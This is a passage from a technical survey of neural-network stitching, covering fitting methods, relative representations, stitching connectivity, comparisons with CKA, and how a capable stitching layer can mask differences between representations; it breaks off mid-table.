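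These maps had full rank, so the rank-one example can't explain why direct matching falls short here. Another weakness is that least squares penalizes errors of the same size equally, even when they affect the receiver differently. Tiny-10 applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, directly after the point where Csiszárik and colleagues joined the networks. If the receiver's normal value is −3 and the stitching layer supplies −1, the squared error is 4, but the next layer gets a zero either way. If the normal value is 1 instead, the squared error is still 4, but the next layer loses a feature it would normally receive.

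Csiszárik and colleagues tried to repair direct matching by giving each error a weight:

$$
\min_{M}\;\lVert (AM-B)\circ W\rVert_F
$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Weights based on how strongly each activation affects the receiver's output brought no consistent gain. Weights that grow with the activation itself significantly improved accuracy on Tiny-10, which suggests that a stitching layer has to get the large activations right.

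They also compared the methods when most of the matrix's entries are zero. Adding the penalty $\alpha\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|$ to either objective drives small entries towards zero, so that each of the receiver's channels depends on only a few of the sender's. Once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, direct matching lost accuracy sharply, but task loss matching could still find a workable map.

Better performance did not mean a closer match. In one experiment on Tiny-10's third layer, Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares map, trained it further on the task loss and tracked the fit to the receiver's own activations,

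$$
R^2=1-\frac{\lVert AM-B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}
$$

$R^2$ fell along with the cross-entropy. Some decline was inevitable, since the least-squares map has the highest $R^2$ of any linear map. But the decline means that the extra accuracy came from moving away from the receiver's normal activations, and Balogh and Jelasity argue that this can produce activations that never normally occur in the receiver.

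### Where training starts

Direct matching with the formulas above gives the same answer every time. Task loss matching depends on where gradient descent starts, because the receiver's later layers are nonlinear and the loss can have several local minima, some much worse than others. A poor result may therefore reflect an unlucky start rather than incompatible networks.

Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers between two copies of Tiny-10 from 50 random starts and from 50 starts at the least-squares solution. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. Earlier researchers who trained maps between layers by gradient descent had the same problem and used only the shallowest layers. Starting task loss matching from the direct match has since become common. Balogh and Jelasity do this,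 as do Athanasiadis and colleagues.

Training a stitching layer from different random starts can produce different matrices that work well. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of successful stitching matrices from different starts and tested the mixtures $\lambda M_1+(1-\lambda)M_2$ for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. On most layers the mixtures worked about as well as the originals, but on the first three layers many did not. The weights of a single stitching matrix at those three layers are therefore poor evidence about which of the sender's channels correspond to which of the receiver's.

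The stitching layer's starting weights matter more in large networks. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2 of 24 and trained a small two-layer stitching network on the task loss, starting from random weights. The stitched network classified only 25.1% of the satellite pictures correctly. The linear classifier on intact DINOv2 did nearly twice as well, and one on SigLIP2 reached 53.5%. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal passes back through so many frozen layers that it gives the stitching layer little useful guidance. At layer 22, where few frozen layers remain, the same procedure reached 68.6%.

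Starting from a direct match raised the result at layer 2 to 33.1%. But with SigLIP2 as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, a direct match gave 35.8%, less than the 38.7% from a random start, so the advantage that Csiszárik and colleagues found in a ten-layer network does not hold for every pair.

### Matching the receiver's later activations

Mai and colleagues also found out why a direct match can be close at the join and still perform badly. Their stitching layers reproduced the receiver's activations there with an average error of around 0.001, but the difference was much larger by the receiver's last layer, especially for early joins. This is probably because each frozen layer works on the slightly wrong output of the one before, so small errors can build up.

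Their remedy, final feature matching, measures the error at the end of the receiver instead:

$$
\min_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\bigl\lVert g_{>k}(s(r(x)))-g(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2\Bigr]
$$

In this formula, $g$ stops at the receiver's final features, before any classifier. Matching these features, like training on soft labels, teaches the stitching layer to imitate the receiver without labelled data. But the final features are a long vector that serves many tasks, so they constrain the stitching layer more than a few class probabilities do. Mai and colleagues use final feature matching mainly as a first stage, before training on the task loss.

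Athanasiadis and colleagues wanted a compromise for a different reason. They call matching at the output "forgiving", because a stitching layer can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions. They call direct matching "penalizing", because it counts errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. Their functional latent alignment compares the stitched network with the intact receiver at the join and at every later layer up to the last but one:

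$$
\min_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=k}^{m-1}c_l\,
\frac{\bigl\lVert g_{k\to l}(s(r(x)))-g_{\le l}(x)\bigr\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}\right]
$$

The receiver has $m$ layers, where $g_{\le l}$ is the first $l$ layers and $g_{k\to l}$ is the layers after layer $k$ up to layer $l$. The first term of the sum therefore compares activations at the join. Dividing by the size of the normal activations keeps layers with large values from dominating. The weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Putting all the weight on the first term gives a scaled form of direct matching.

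In the rank-one example, suppose the sum includes one later layer, which outputs only coordinate 1. The map that keeps coordinate 2 has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.10$ at the join and 1 at the later layer, an average of 0.55. The map that keeps coordinate 1 has errors of $10/\sqrt{101}\approx 1.00$ and 0, an average of 0.50. Functional latent alignment therefore selects the useful map, which keeps coordinate 1, by a narrow margin. Each further layer that carries only coordinate 1 would widen that margin.

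### Relative representations

It is also possible to dispense with the fitted map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If a network turns an input $x$ into the activations $e_x$ and the anchors $a_1,\dots,a_q$ into $e_{a_1},\dots,e_{a_q}$, the relative representation of $x$ is

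$$
\bigl(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\;\dots,\;\cos(e_x,e_{a_q})\bigr)
$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one network represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new input as (3, 4). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network that has learned the same representation turned by 90° gives the anchors as (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input as (−4, 3), and the cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8. Rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale all leave the result unchanged. A shift does not, although networks often centre their activations anyway.

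Two networks whose activations differ only in these ways produce the same relative representation, so one can replace the other without training. But the receiver has to take cosines as its input, so the method can't join two finished networks as they are. Moschella and colleagues train the receiver once on relative representations from one sender and then attach other senders to it. Because the method has no stitching layer that could learn the task or compensate for a mismatch, a success is stronger evidence of similarity than a successful affine stitch.

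Moschella and colleagues tested the method on four pretrained text encoders, which are transformers that turn text into vectors: two versions of BERT (one case-sensitive, one not), ELECTRA and RoBERTa. They took the 768-number vector that each encoder produces at a special summary token in its last layer, trained a classifier on one encoder's vectors and then tested it on another's. The classifiers sorted questions by type (TREC), encyclopedia entries by subject (DBpedia) and Amazon reviews by star rating. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct.

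| Dataset | Original vectors, same encoder | Original vectors, other encoder | Relative, same encoder | Relative, other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 6 classes | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| DBpedia, 14 classes | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon, 2 classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon, 5 classes | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Exchanging the original vectors gave results near guessing. Relative representations recovered much but not all of the loss, and the DBpedia score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Changing to cosines also lowered scores by a few points before any exchange. Since the join comes after the encoder's last layer, the experiment doesn't test the layers inside the encoder.

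The method also worked between languages. A classifier trained on English reviews with an English RoBERTa and relative representations scored 90.1 on the two-class task. The same classifier scored 82.8 on Spanish reviews encoded by a Spanish RoBERTa, 78.5 on French reviews with a French one, and 65.7 on Japanese reviews with a Japanese one. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations, so each encoder had the same set in its own language. Replacing them with Wikipedia sentence pairs unrelated to the reviews lowered the score by four points for Spanish and eight for French, but did not lower it for Japanese.

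A year later, much the same group returned to fitted maps. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, use the anchors as matched pairs and compute a map from one network's activations to the other's, which is direct matching on a small set of inputs. The receiver can then be an ordinary classifier trained on its own encoder's vectors. On TREC, with a larger set of text encoders and linear classifiers, they obtained these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

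| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.87 |
| Affine map | 0.82 |
| Procrustes rotation | 0.79 |
| Least-squares linear map | 0.74 |
| Relative representations | 0.36 |
| Original vectors, unchanged | 0.20 |

Relative representations did far worse here than in the earlier TREC experiment, so their success depends heavily on the encoders and classifiers. Maiorca and colleagues first standardized the mean and spread of each coordinate. The rotation then did almost as well as the affine map, so the encoders' final vectors differ mostly by a rotation once standardized.

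The rotation also beat the least-squares map. The least-squares map is chosen from all linear maps, including rotations, so it fits the anchors at least as well, but this doesn't guarantee a better fit on other inputs. Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as the vectors have coordinates, and with so few, an unrestricted matrix can overfit the anchors more easily than a rotation can. Even a rotation becomes unreliable with very few anchors. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) improves on it for image encoders when there are 50 anchors or fewer, by using the anchors to find more matching pairs before computing the rotation.

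## What stitching found in image networks

The main evidence that separately trained image networks have compatible representations comes from two 2021 papers, one by Csiszárik and colleagues and one by Bansal and colleagues. Both report that networks of the same architecture can be stitched together at most points with little loss of accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues, Balogh and Jelasity, and Smith and colleagues later disputed what those results mean, describing stitches that succeed where one would expect the representations to differ.

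### Networks that differ only in their random start

The simplest case is a pair of networks with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Csiszárik and colleagues found that an affine stitching layer could match every such pair they tested. They used three architectures, trained with and without batch normalization, and two versions of gradient descent, SGD and Adam. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. The worst result was a relative accuracy of 80%, from stitching ResNet-20 after its first convolution. An intact ResNet-20 is about 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, so this is a loss of about 18 percentage points.

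Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs from six architectures on CIFAR-10. Four were residual networks: ResNet-18, versions of it with half and twice as many channels, and the deeper ResNet-164. The others were a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which they trained on five million synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10. At every join, the test error was at most about 3 points higher than that of the intact networks. Pairs trained on entirely different pictures from the same distribution gave a similar result, so the compatibility doesn't come from memorizing the same examples.

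Width may explain part of the gap between 18 points and 3. ResNet-20's first convolution has only 16 channels, while the standard ResNet-18 in the other study has 64. Csiszárik and colleagues tested ResNet-20s up to four times the usual width and found that relative accuracy, already high at most joins, rose as the networks got wider. Wider networks may have room for more of the useful features and so end up more alike. But widening the networks also enlarges the stitching layer, from 256 weights for 16 channels to 4,096 for 64, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

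### Stitching connectivity

Bansal and colleagues call two networks of the same architecture "stitching-connected" if they can be stitched at all layers with a low penalty. Let $S_i$ be the network that takes its first $i$ layers from B and the rest from A. For networks with $L$ layers, $S_0$ is A itself and $S_L$ is B, so the sequence leads from one to the other. With three layers, and with each stitching layer merged into the layer after it, the sequence looks like this:

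| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | A | A | A |
| $S_1$ | B | A, adapted | A |
| $S_2$ | B | B | A, adapted |
| $S_3$ | B | B | B |

The name alludes to mode connectivity, an earlier discovery about networks' weights. A mode is a set of weights at which training ends. Several groups found that a curved path through the space of possible weights usually connects two modes, with almost constant loss along the way (recounted in Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*). This may be partly due to symmetries, which are changes to the weights, such as reordering the neurons, that leave the loss unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) relates the connectedness of the loss's minima to these symmetries.

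Linear mode connectivity is the stricter condition that the straight path also works. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights and Err is the test error, it requires

$$
\mathrm{Err}\bigl(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\bigr)\approx\mathrm{Err}(\theta_A)\qquad\text{for all }\alpha\in[0,1]
$$

Two independently trained networks usually fail this test, because averaging their weights mixes neurons that do unrelated things. Researchers know two ways to get pairs that pass. They can train one network briefly, copy it, and finish training the copies separately, or they can train two networks independently and then reorder the neurons of one to match the other. For the second method, Zhou and colleagues used ResNets 32 times wider than normal, following earlier work in which this width was needed to remove the rise in error along the path.

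Stitching works at ordinary widths, but it is a weaker requirement than reordering. Reordering has to align every layer at once using only permutations, while each stitched network uses one affine map at one depth. The stitching sequence also moves from one network to the next by replacing whole layers, so it isn't a continuous path, and the test doesn't cover the weights in between. However, every network in the sequence is easy to interpret because all but one of its layers come unchanged from A or B.

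Mode connectivity concerns only the loss, but Zhou and colleagues found that it extends to representations. When two networks satisfied the linear condition, averaging their weights gave a network whose activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' activations at nearly every layer. The two original networks' activations clearly differed from each other, so this result wasn't trivial.

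Bansal and colleagues conjecture that, for natural architectures and data, two networks trained independently by the same procedure are almost always stitching-connected. A network with far more weights than it needs can fit its training data in exponentially many ways, even counting all reorderings of its neurons as one solution. These solutions could classify pictures by quite different means, some by memorizing the training set. If the conjecture is right, SGD selects solutions with essentially the same internal representations from this much more varied set.

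This would add to a bias that researchers already attribute to SGD. According to work summarised in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), SGD favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and the preference is stronger with smaller batches. Stitching connectivity differs from flatness in that it relates two solutions rather than describing the surroundings of one.

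The conjecture covers almost all solutions, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of two networks from each of six architectures on one small classification task. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, networks trained with Adam also matched, so the effect isn't specific to plain SGD. Attributing it to the training method would require finding accurate networks in some other way and showing that they fail to stitch. Bansal and colleagues argue that such networks could exist but do not test any.

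### Different training goals

Two networks trained on the same labels might be expected to resemble each other, so Bansal and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of one picture and different vectors for different pictures. A linear classifier trained on the finished representation then assigns the classes, so the labels affect only the last layer.

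They took ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet by three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and joined their early layers to the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The networks were all about 75% accurate, except SimCLR's, at 68.8%. The penalty was at most about 5 points. They also stitched a SimCLR ResNet-18 and a supervised one in both directions on CIFAR-10, and the penalty never exceeded 3 points, the same range as for two supervised networks with different random starting weights. By this measure, changing the training goal mattered no more than changing the starting weights.

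Less informative labels had little effect on early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to distinguish animals from objects, and others on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. They joined the early layers of each to a network trained on the correct ten-class labels. In the first half of the network, these layers worked as well as the receiving network's own, except when all the labels were random. Later layers depended more on the labels, which fits Lenc and Vedaldi's view that early layers are generic and later ones specialized.

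The networks in all these pairs had learned from the same kind of pictures. In 2026, Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which differ in both training data and objective. They tested the stitched networks on satellite pictures, on identifying animal species and aircraft models, and on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The network with a foreign sender scored higher than the self-stitched receiver in 20 of the 22 comparisons they tabulate. In the other two, both on aircraft, it was behind by half a point or less. These results needed a two-layer stitching network and a first training stage that matched final features, so they don't show that an affine map would have been enough.

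### Better layers in weaker networks

The Anna Karenina picture predicts that a strong sender improves a weak receiver, which Bansal and colleagues call "more is better". They also tested this prediction with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, varying the network's width, how long they trained it and how much data they used.

In the data experiment, senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 pictures were each joined to a receiver trained on 10,000. The sender trained on 25,000 pictures made the receiver more accurate. All the senders did about equally well at the first few layers, but in the middle of the network, accuracy fell rapidly as the sender's training set got smaller.

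The improvement might not have happened. A network trained on few pictures might have detected only simple features, such as a patch of sky, while one trained on many might have detected only complex ones, such as a furry ear. In that case, the weaker network's later layers could not have used the stronger network's output.

Longer training had a similar effect. Senders trained for 40, 80 and 160 epochs (passes through the training data) were each stitched to a receiver trained for 80, and the longer-trained representations worked better. Early layers reached their final quality sooner than later ones. Senders with twice the usual number of channels also improved narrower receivers, but narrow senders didn't improve wide receivers.

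Smith and colleagues have since argued that such improvements don't necessarily mean the representation is better, because adding a stitching layer can raise accuracy by itself. This objection weakens the ranking of senders less in the data and training-time experiments, which change only the sender's training and keep the receiver and the size of the stitching layer the same. The width experiment is weaker evidence, because a wider sender also gives the stitching layer more inputs and weights.

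The data experiment suggested that the first and last layers could be trained on few pictures. To test this, Bansal and colleagues took these layers, about half the network, from a network trained on 5,000 pictures, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network came within about 2 points of a fully trained one according to the main text, or about 3 according to the appendix. They concluded that networks are modular to some degree, since one can replace a layer with a better one without retraining everything else.

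### Assembling networks from parts

Engineers use the same modularity to build new networks from existing ones. *Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) presents a method that cuts pretrained networks into blocks and searches for a combination that fits a given computing budget. A network assembled this way was more than 78% accurate on ImageNet with all its blocks frozen. The method in *StitchNet* (2023) selects fragments whose compatibility exceeds a threshold, then merges the map between two fragments into the weights of the second.

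*Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) joins three pretrained vision transformers of different sizes. Moving the join produces networks that balance speed and accuracy differently, so a user can choose one that suits a particular device. *KLAS* (2026) also balances speed and accuracy, using the similarity of representations to decide where to stitch.

Mai and colleagues used stitching to reduce the computing resources needed by systems with several vision networks. Programs that answer questions about pictures sometimes feed a language model the output of both CLIP and DINOv2, which doubles the resources needed for the vision part. In the team's "stitch tree", the two networks share their early layers and keep separate later ones. With 14 shared layers, the system kept 84% of the benefit of the second network while using 39% of the extra resources. With 22 shared layers, it kept 45% of the benefit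 while using 4.3% of the extra resources.

Hospitals have another reason to combine networks, since privacy rules often prevent them from pooling patients' scans. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) combined two networks that outline part of the bowel in MRI scans, one trained at a hospital in Leiden and the other in Amsterdam. They did the same with two networks that find polyps in endoscopy images. Averaging the two networks' outputs made results worse on the data of whichever party had the larger dataset. Guijt and colleagues then added two stitching layers at a matching depth, one in each direction, and averaged each network's activations with the translated activations of the other. A well-placed pair of layers recovered much of the lost accuracy, and training it required no labels. Pairs placed around 60% of the way through the networks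 generally worked best, while early ones made little difference.

None of these applications needs the two representations to be the same. The assembled network is just as useful if the stitching layer does part of the task itself. Some methods don't keep the original parts frozen. Guijt and colleagues describe the training in *Stitchable Neural Networks* as updating the whole network once the stitching layers have a reasonable starting point. Differences between the parts can also help. Mai and colleagues point out that if a stitching layer perfectly reproduced the receiver's own activations, the sender could add nothing.

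### Disagreements with CKA

For several of the pairs above, Bansal and colleagues also computed CKA. The two methods often disagreed.

| Difference between the networks | CKA | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR or supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| 5,000 or 25,000 training pictures | As low as 0 | Better-trained sender improves a receiver trained on 10,000 |
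| One quarter or twice the usual width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wide senders improve narrower receivers |
| 80 or 160 epochs of training | Similar | Longer-trained sender improves the receiver |

Bansal and colleagues explain the SimCLR result by saying that the representations differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. The rows for data and width also reflect CKA's symmetry.

They also favour stitching because its results better fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. This argument is circular if stitching is meant to test that intuition. A measure that was too lenient would fit it as well, and the disagreement between stitching and CKA doesn't show which measure is wrong.

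Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately made CKA and stitching accuracy disagree. They stitched a trained ResNet to itself, starting with a stitching layer that passed the activations through unchanged, so CKA across the join was exactly 1. They then trained the layer to make CKA as low as possible while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. Ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

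Shuffled pixels are one case in which CKA can stay high when a network no longer works. Csiszárik and colleagues cite another, from a study of networks that learn several tasks in succession. CKA stayed constant in that study while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

The self-stitching experiment is usually taken as a warning about CKA, but it also casts doubt on stitching, because the receiver kept its accuracy on activations that training had moved away from its normal ones.

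### From a working stitch to a shared representation

The argument from these results to the Anna Karenina picture has several steps:

1. The stitched network does the task about as well as the receiver.
2. The receiver's later layers stay frozen, so the activations that reach them must contain what they need for the task.
3. The stitching layer only aligns the two representations. It puts the sender's information into the receiver's format and does none of the task itself.
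4. The sender's representation therefore already contains, in accessible form, what the receiver's later layers need.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is narrower than "the two networks represent the same things". The sender may encode much that the receiver never uses, and a ten-class task may need only a small part of what either network encodes. Csiszárik and colleagues stay close to the narrower claim, calling representations "matchable". Bansal and colleagues go further and equate stitching connectivity with having essentially equivalent internal representations.

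The third step is an assumption that the stitched network's accuracy can't establish. Bansal and colleagues defended it by keeping the stitching layer simple and checking that an untrained sender gives a high penalty, at least at later layers.

Mai and colleagues later obtained more direct evidence. They fitted stitching layers between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 22 on 1.1 million general pictures, using final feature matching and no labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the stitched network's output. With DINOv2 as the sender, the stitched network classified 53.8% of the satellite pictures correctly, compared with 54.7% when they had fitted the stitching layer on satellite pictures. For animal species, the figures were 77.5% and 77.3%. A layer fitted without labels on general pictures can't have learned to classify satellite pictures, so in this case most of the accuracy must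 come from the two networks and the final classifier.

The 2021 experiments mostly trained the stitching layer on the same task used to score it, which makes it more open to doubt that successful stitching shows two networks represent the same things. An affine map can't create information that the sender lacks, but it can amplify a weak signal that the sender's later layers would not use, and it can give the receiver activations unlike any that its early layers produce.

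## How a capable stitching layer hides differences

A stitching layer is supposed to only translate between two representations. That assumption is less safe when the layer has more capacity, meaning it can compute a richer set of functions. A layer with enough capacity can compensate for differences between the representations, so that the stitched network scores well even if they have little in common.

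### Recomputing the receiver's activations

The loophole in Lenc and Vedaldi's definition of equivalence applies to the stitching penalty too. If $r(x)$ still determines the picture $x$, some map can recover the picture and run the receiver's first $k$ layers, $g_{\le k}$, on it. A stitching layer with

$$
s(r(x)) = g_{\le k}(x)
$$

gives the receiver exactly the activations that it normally gets, so the penalty is zero. The argument doesn't require the sender to have learned anything. Even the raw pixels would pass as a representation, with a copy of the receiver's own early layers as the stitching layer.

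Untrained networks often preserve enough information about their input for a capable stitching layer to produce what the receiving network needs. ResNet-18's first convolution turns a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 numbers into 65,536 activations, and random filters with that many outputs rarely lose any information. If the stitching layer could compute any function, nearly every such sender would pass the stitching test.

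A theorem in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows how the penalty depends on the family of stitching layers when the loss is the squared error. Let $R$ be the intact receiver's average loss and $R_s$ the stitched network's loss with the best permitted layer. Let $E$ be the smallest mean squared error with which a permitted layer can reproduce the receiver's activations, and let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference between two activations. The result is equivalent to

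$$
\sqrt{R_s}\;\le\;\sqrt{R}+\kappa\sqrt{E}
$$

For example, with $R=0.04$, $\kappa=2$ and $E=0.01$, the stitched network's loss is at most 0.16. Enlarging the family of stitching layers never raises $E$, and when $E$ is zero the bound rules out a penalty for any sender. Two representations that align closely can therefore be stitched, but so can some that don't align.

### Supplying one activation per class

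A stitching layer can also succeed while passing on much less information. Suppose it classifies each picture and outputs a fixed activation for that class, such as the one that the receiver's early layers produce for a particularly clear picture of a cat. The receiver's later layers then get the same input for every picture classified as a cat, and the stitched network is exactly as accurate as the classifier in its stitching layer. With ten classes, at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits of information about each picture pass through the stitching layer. The two networks could represent everything else in the picture differently without affecting the stitched network's accuracy.

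This looks like a job for a nonlinear layer, but an affine map can do it if the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each class. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ be the centres of the clusters, written as column vectors, and let $t_1,\dots,t_K$ be any targets among the receiver's possible activations. The centres are affinely independent if the $K-1$ differences $\mu_1-\mu_K,\dots,\mu_{K-1}-\mu_K$ are linearly independent, which requires at least $K-1$ dimensions. Let $D$ be the matrix with these differences as its columns, and $T$ the matrix with the columns $t_1-t_K,\dots,t_{K-1}-t_K$. Then choose

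$$
M=TD^{\dagger},\qquad b=t_K-M\mu_K
$$

Because the columns of $D$ are independent, $D^{\dagger}D$ is the identity matrix and $MD=T$. Each difference between two centres therefore goes to the corresponding difference between two targets, and the constant $b$ puts them in the right place:

$$
M\mu_c+b=t_c\qquad\text{for every class } c
$$

Take ten classes and 512 dimensions, the number of channels in ResNet-18's last stage, although nine dimensions would be enough. Each output coordinate has 513 adjustable numbers (512 weights and a constant) and must satisfy only ten equations, one for each class, which leaves 503 degrees of freedom. Ten centres in 512 dimensions are affinely independent unless they satisfy an exact linear relation, which measured activations practically never do. The matrix $M$ has rank at most nine, so a bottleneck of rank 16, the widest that Csiszárik and colleagues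 tried, doesn't exclude it.

The map works for any choice of targets. The same formula can send the sender's cats to the receiver's typical truck and its trucks to a typical frog. Each of the $10!$, or 3,628,800, ways to pair ten clusters with ten targets has an exact solution. So when a stitching layer trained on the task loss finds the correct pairing, it may have learned that pairing from the labels rather than from any similarity between the two networks.

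The usual rules for choosing a stitching layer don't prevent it from translating only the class labels in a representation. Athanasiadis and colleagues require that the stitched network have no more capacity than the two partial networks together, and Bansal and colleagues require that it keep the receiver's architecture. An affine map that merges into a neighbouring layer satisfies both rules, whether or not it translates the rest of the representation.

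At the last possible join, directly before the receiver's final linear classifier, the receiver has no influence on the best achievable score. Let $W$ be that classifier's matrix, with one row per class, and $S$ the stitching matrix, so that the stitched network computes $WS\,r(x)$ from the sender's activations $r(x)$. If the rows of $W$ are independent, then for any matrix $V$ of the right size, choosing $S=W^{\dagger}V$, where $W^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, gives $WS=V$. The stitched network can therefore compute exactly the linear classifiers on the sender's activations, which makes stitching at this point equivalent to a linear probe. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* states as a lemma that the stitching error equals the error of the best linear classifier on the sender's own representation.

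### Where the affine shortcut fails

A real picture's activations differ from the centre of its class, $\mu_c$, by some $\varepsilon$, and the map sends $\mu_c+\varepsilon$ to $t_c+M\varepsilon$. The map can remove variation in directions that don't separate the classes. Along directions that do separate them, it stretches the gap between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor.

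For example, suppose two classes have centres at −1 and +1 along a single direction, and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the gap between them is ten standard deviations. An affine layer that sends the centres to −10 and +10 also raises the standard deviation to 2. The gap is still ten standard deviations, and the receiver gets two clean clusters. If the original standard deviation is 1, the gap is two standard deviations both before and after the map, and with normally distributed activations about 16% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. An affine map sends a point halfway between the two centres to a point halfway between their targets, whereas a nonlinear layer could push each picture towards the nearer target.

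The shortcut therefore works only if a linear classifier could already separate the sender's classes fairly well. Late layers of a trained classifier usually meet this condition and early layers usually don't, so the shortcut is a greater worry at late joins.

In a convolutional network, the 1×1 convolution applies the same map at every position. To supply a complete typical activation for each of ten classes on a grid with $P$ positions, it must send $10P$ points to $10P$ targets. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d+1$ points can be affinely independent. The table gives these numbers for the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18.

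| Stage | Grid | Channels | Points to send | Most that can be affinely independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 64 | 10,240 | 65 |
| 2 | 16×16 | 128 | 2,560 | 129 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 256 | 640 | 257 |
| 4 | 4×4 | 512 | 160 | 513 |

Only the last stage has enough dimensions for the stitching layer to fit arbitrary targets. Stitching is less likely to mislead at earlier stages, but it still can, because the receiver will classify many different arrays as a cat and the stitching layer needs to produce only one of them. Smith and colleagues later successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained networks through a 1×1 convolution.

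Bansal and colleagues describe their stitching layers as having "very low capacity". Their capacity is low compared with a whole network's, but a map from 512 dimensions to 512 has more than a ten-class problem needs. The same map has too few dimensions to send the centres of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to arbitrary targets, while the 2,048 channels at the end of a ResNet-50 are enough. Whether a stitching layer counts as simple therefore depends on its form, the number of classes, and how well the sender has already separated them.

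### Controls for learning in the stitching layer

Bansal and colleagues' main check on the stitching layer was to use an untrained network as the sender. If the stitching layer were solving the task by itself, the penalty would have stayed low at every join. The penalty was high at later joins for both ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The low penalty at the earliest joins could mean that random early filters do much the same job as trained ones, or that the stitching layer compensated for their differences. Bansal and colleagues therefore also computed CKA between the untrained ResNet-18 and the trained one. CKA involves no training, so a stitching layer can't inflate it, and the early layers were similar by this measure too. This supports the view that the filters are alike, although the early representations would resemble each other anyway, because neither network has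 changed the image much by that point.

The control with an untrained sender shows that the stitching layer can't classify pictures from just any activations. It doesn't rule out the shortcut of producing one activation per class, because that shortcut needs well-separated clusters, which the late layers of an untrained network don't provide. A trained sender does provide them, whichever features it uses to tell the classes apart. A better control would be a sender that has clear clusters but nothing else in common with the receiver.

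The second check compared filter sizes, and the test error hardly changed. Between layers with 64 channels, going from 1×1 to 9×9 filters multiplies the number of weights by 81, from 4,096 to 331,776. This was still a weak test of whether the good results depended on capacity, because Bansal and colleagues ran it only between two trained networks. The 1×1 layer already came within about 3 points of the intact networks, so larger filters had little left to gain. The result shows that mixing neighbouring positions isn't necessary, but not that the 1×1 layer was weak enough to begin with. Repeating the check with an untrained sender would be more informative, since a penalty that fell as the filters grew would be a direct sign of learning by the stitching layer.

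The third comparison, full fine-tuning on top of an untrained ResNet-164's early layers, failed to distinguish the untrained network from a trained one. This result justifies keeping the receiver frozen. Retraining the whole upper network hides a difference between trained and untrained senders that a 1×1 convolution reveals at late joins. None of the three checks shows how capable a stitching layer between these two can be before it hides that difference.

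### Three stitching layers for large vision networks

Mai and colleagues had a harder capacity problem because they stitched vision foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of pictures for use in many later tasks. They used DINOv2, which had learned from about 142 million unlabelled pictures; its successor, DINOv3; CLIP, which had learned from about 400 million pictures with captions; and SigLIP2. None came with a classifier for the test tasks, so the stitching layer could improve the score by adapting the activations to the task as well as by joining the networks.

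The main test was to sort satellite pictures into 62 categories of land use, with 14,260 pictures for training and 1,612 for testing. The table extends the comparison of the linear layer, the two-layer network and the adapted transformer block to six joins and both directions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the small trainable weights to the block. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly, and D and S stand for DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

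| Join after layer | D to S, linear | D to S, two-layer | D to S, LoRA | S to D, linear | S to D, two-layer | S to D, LoRA |
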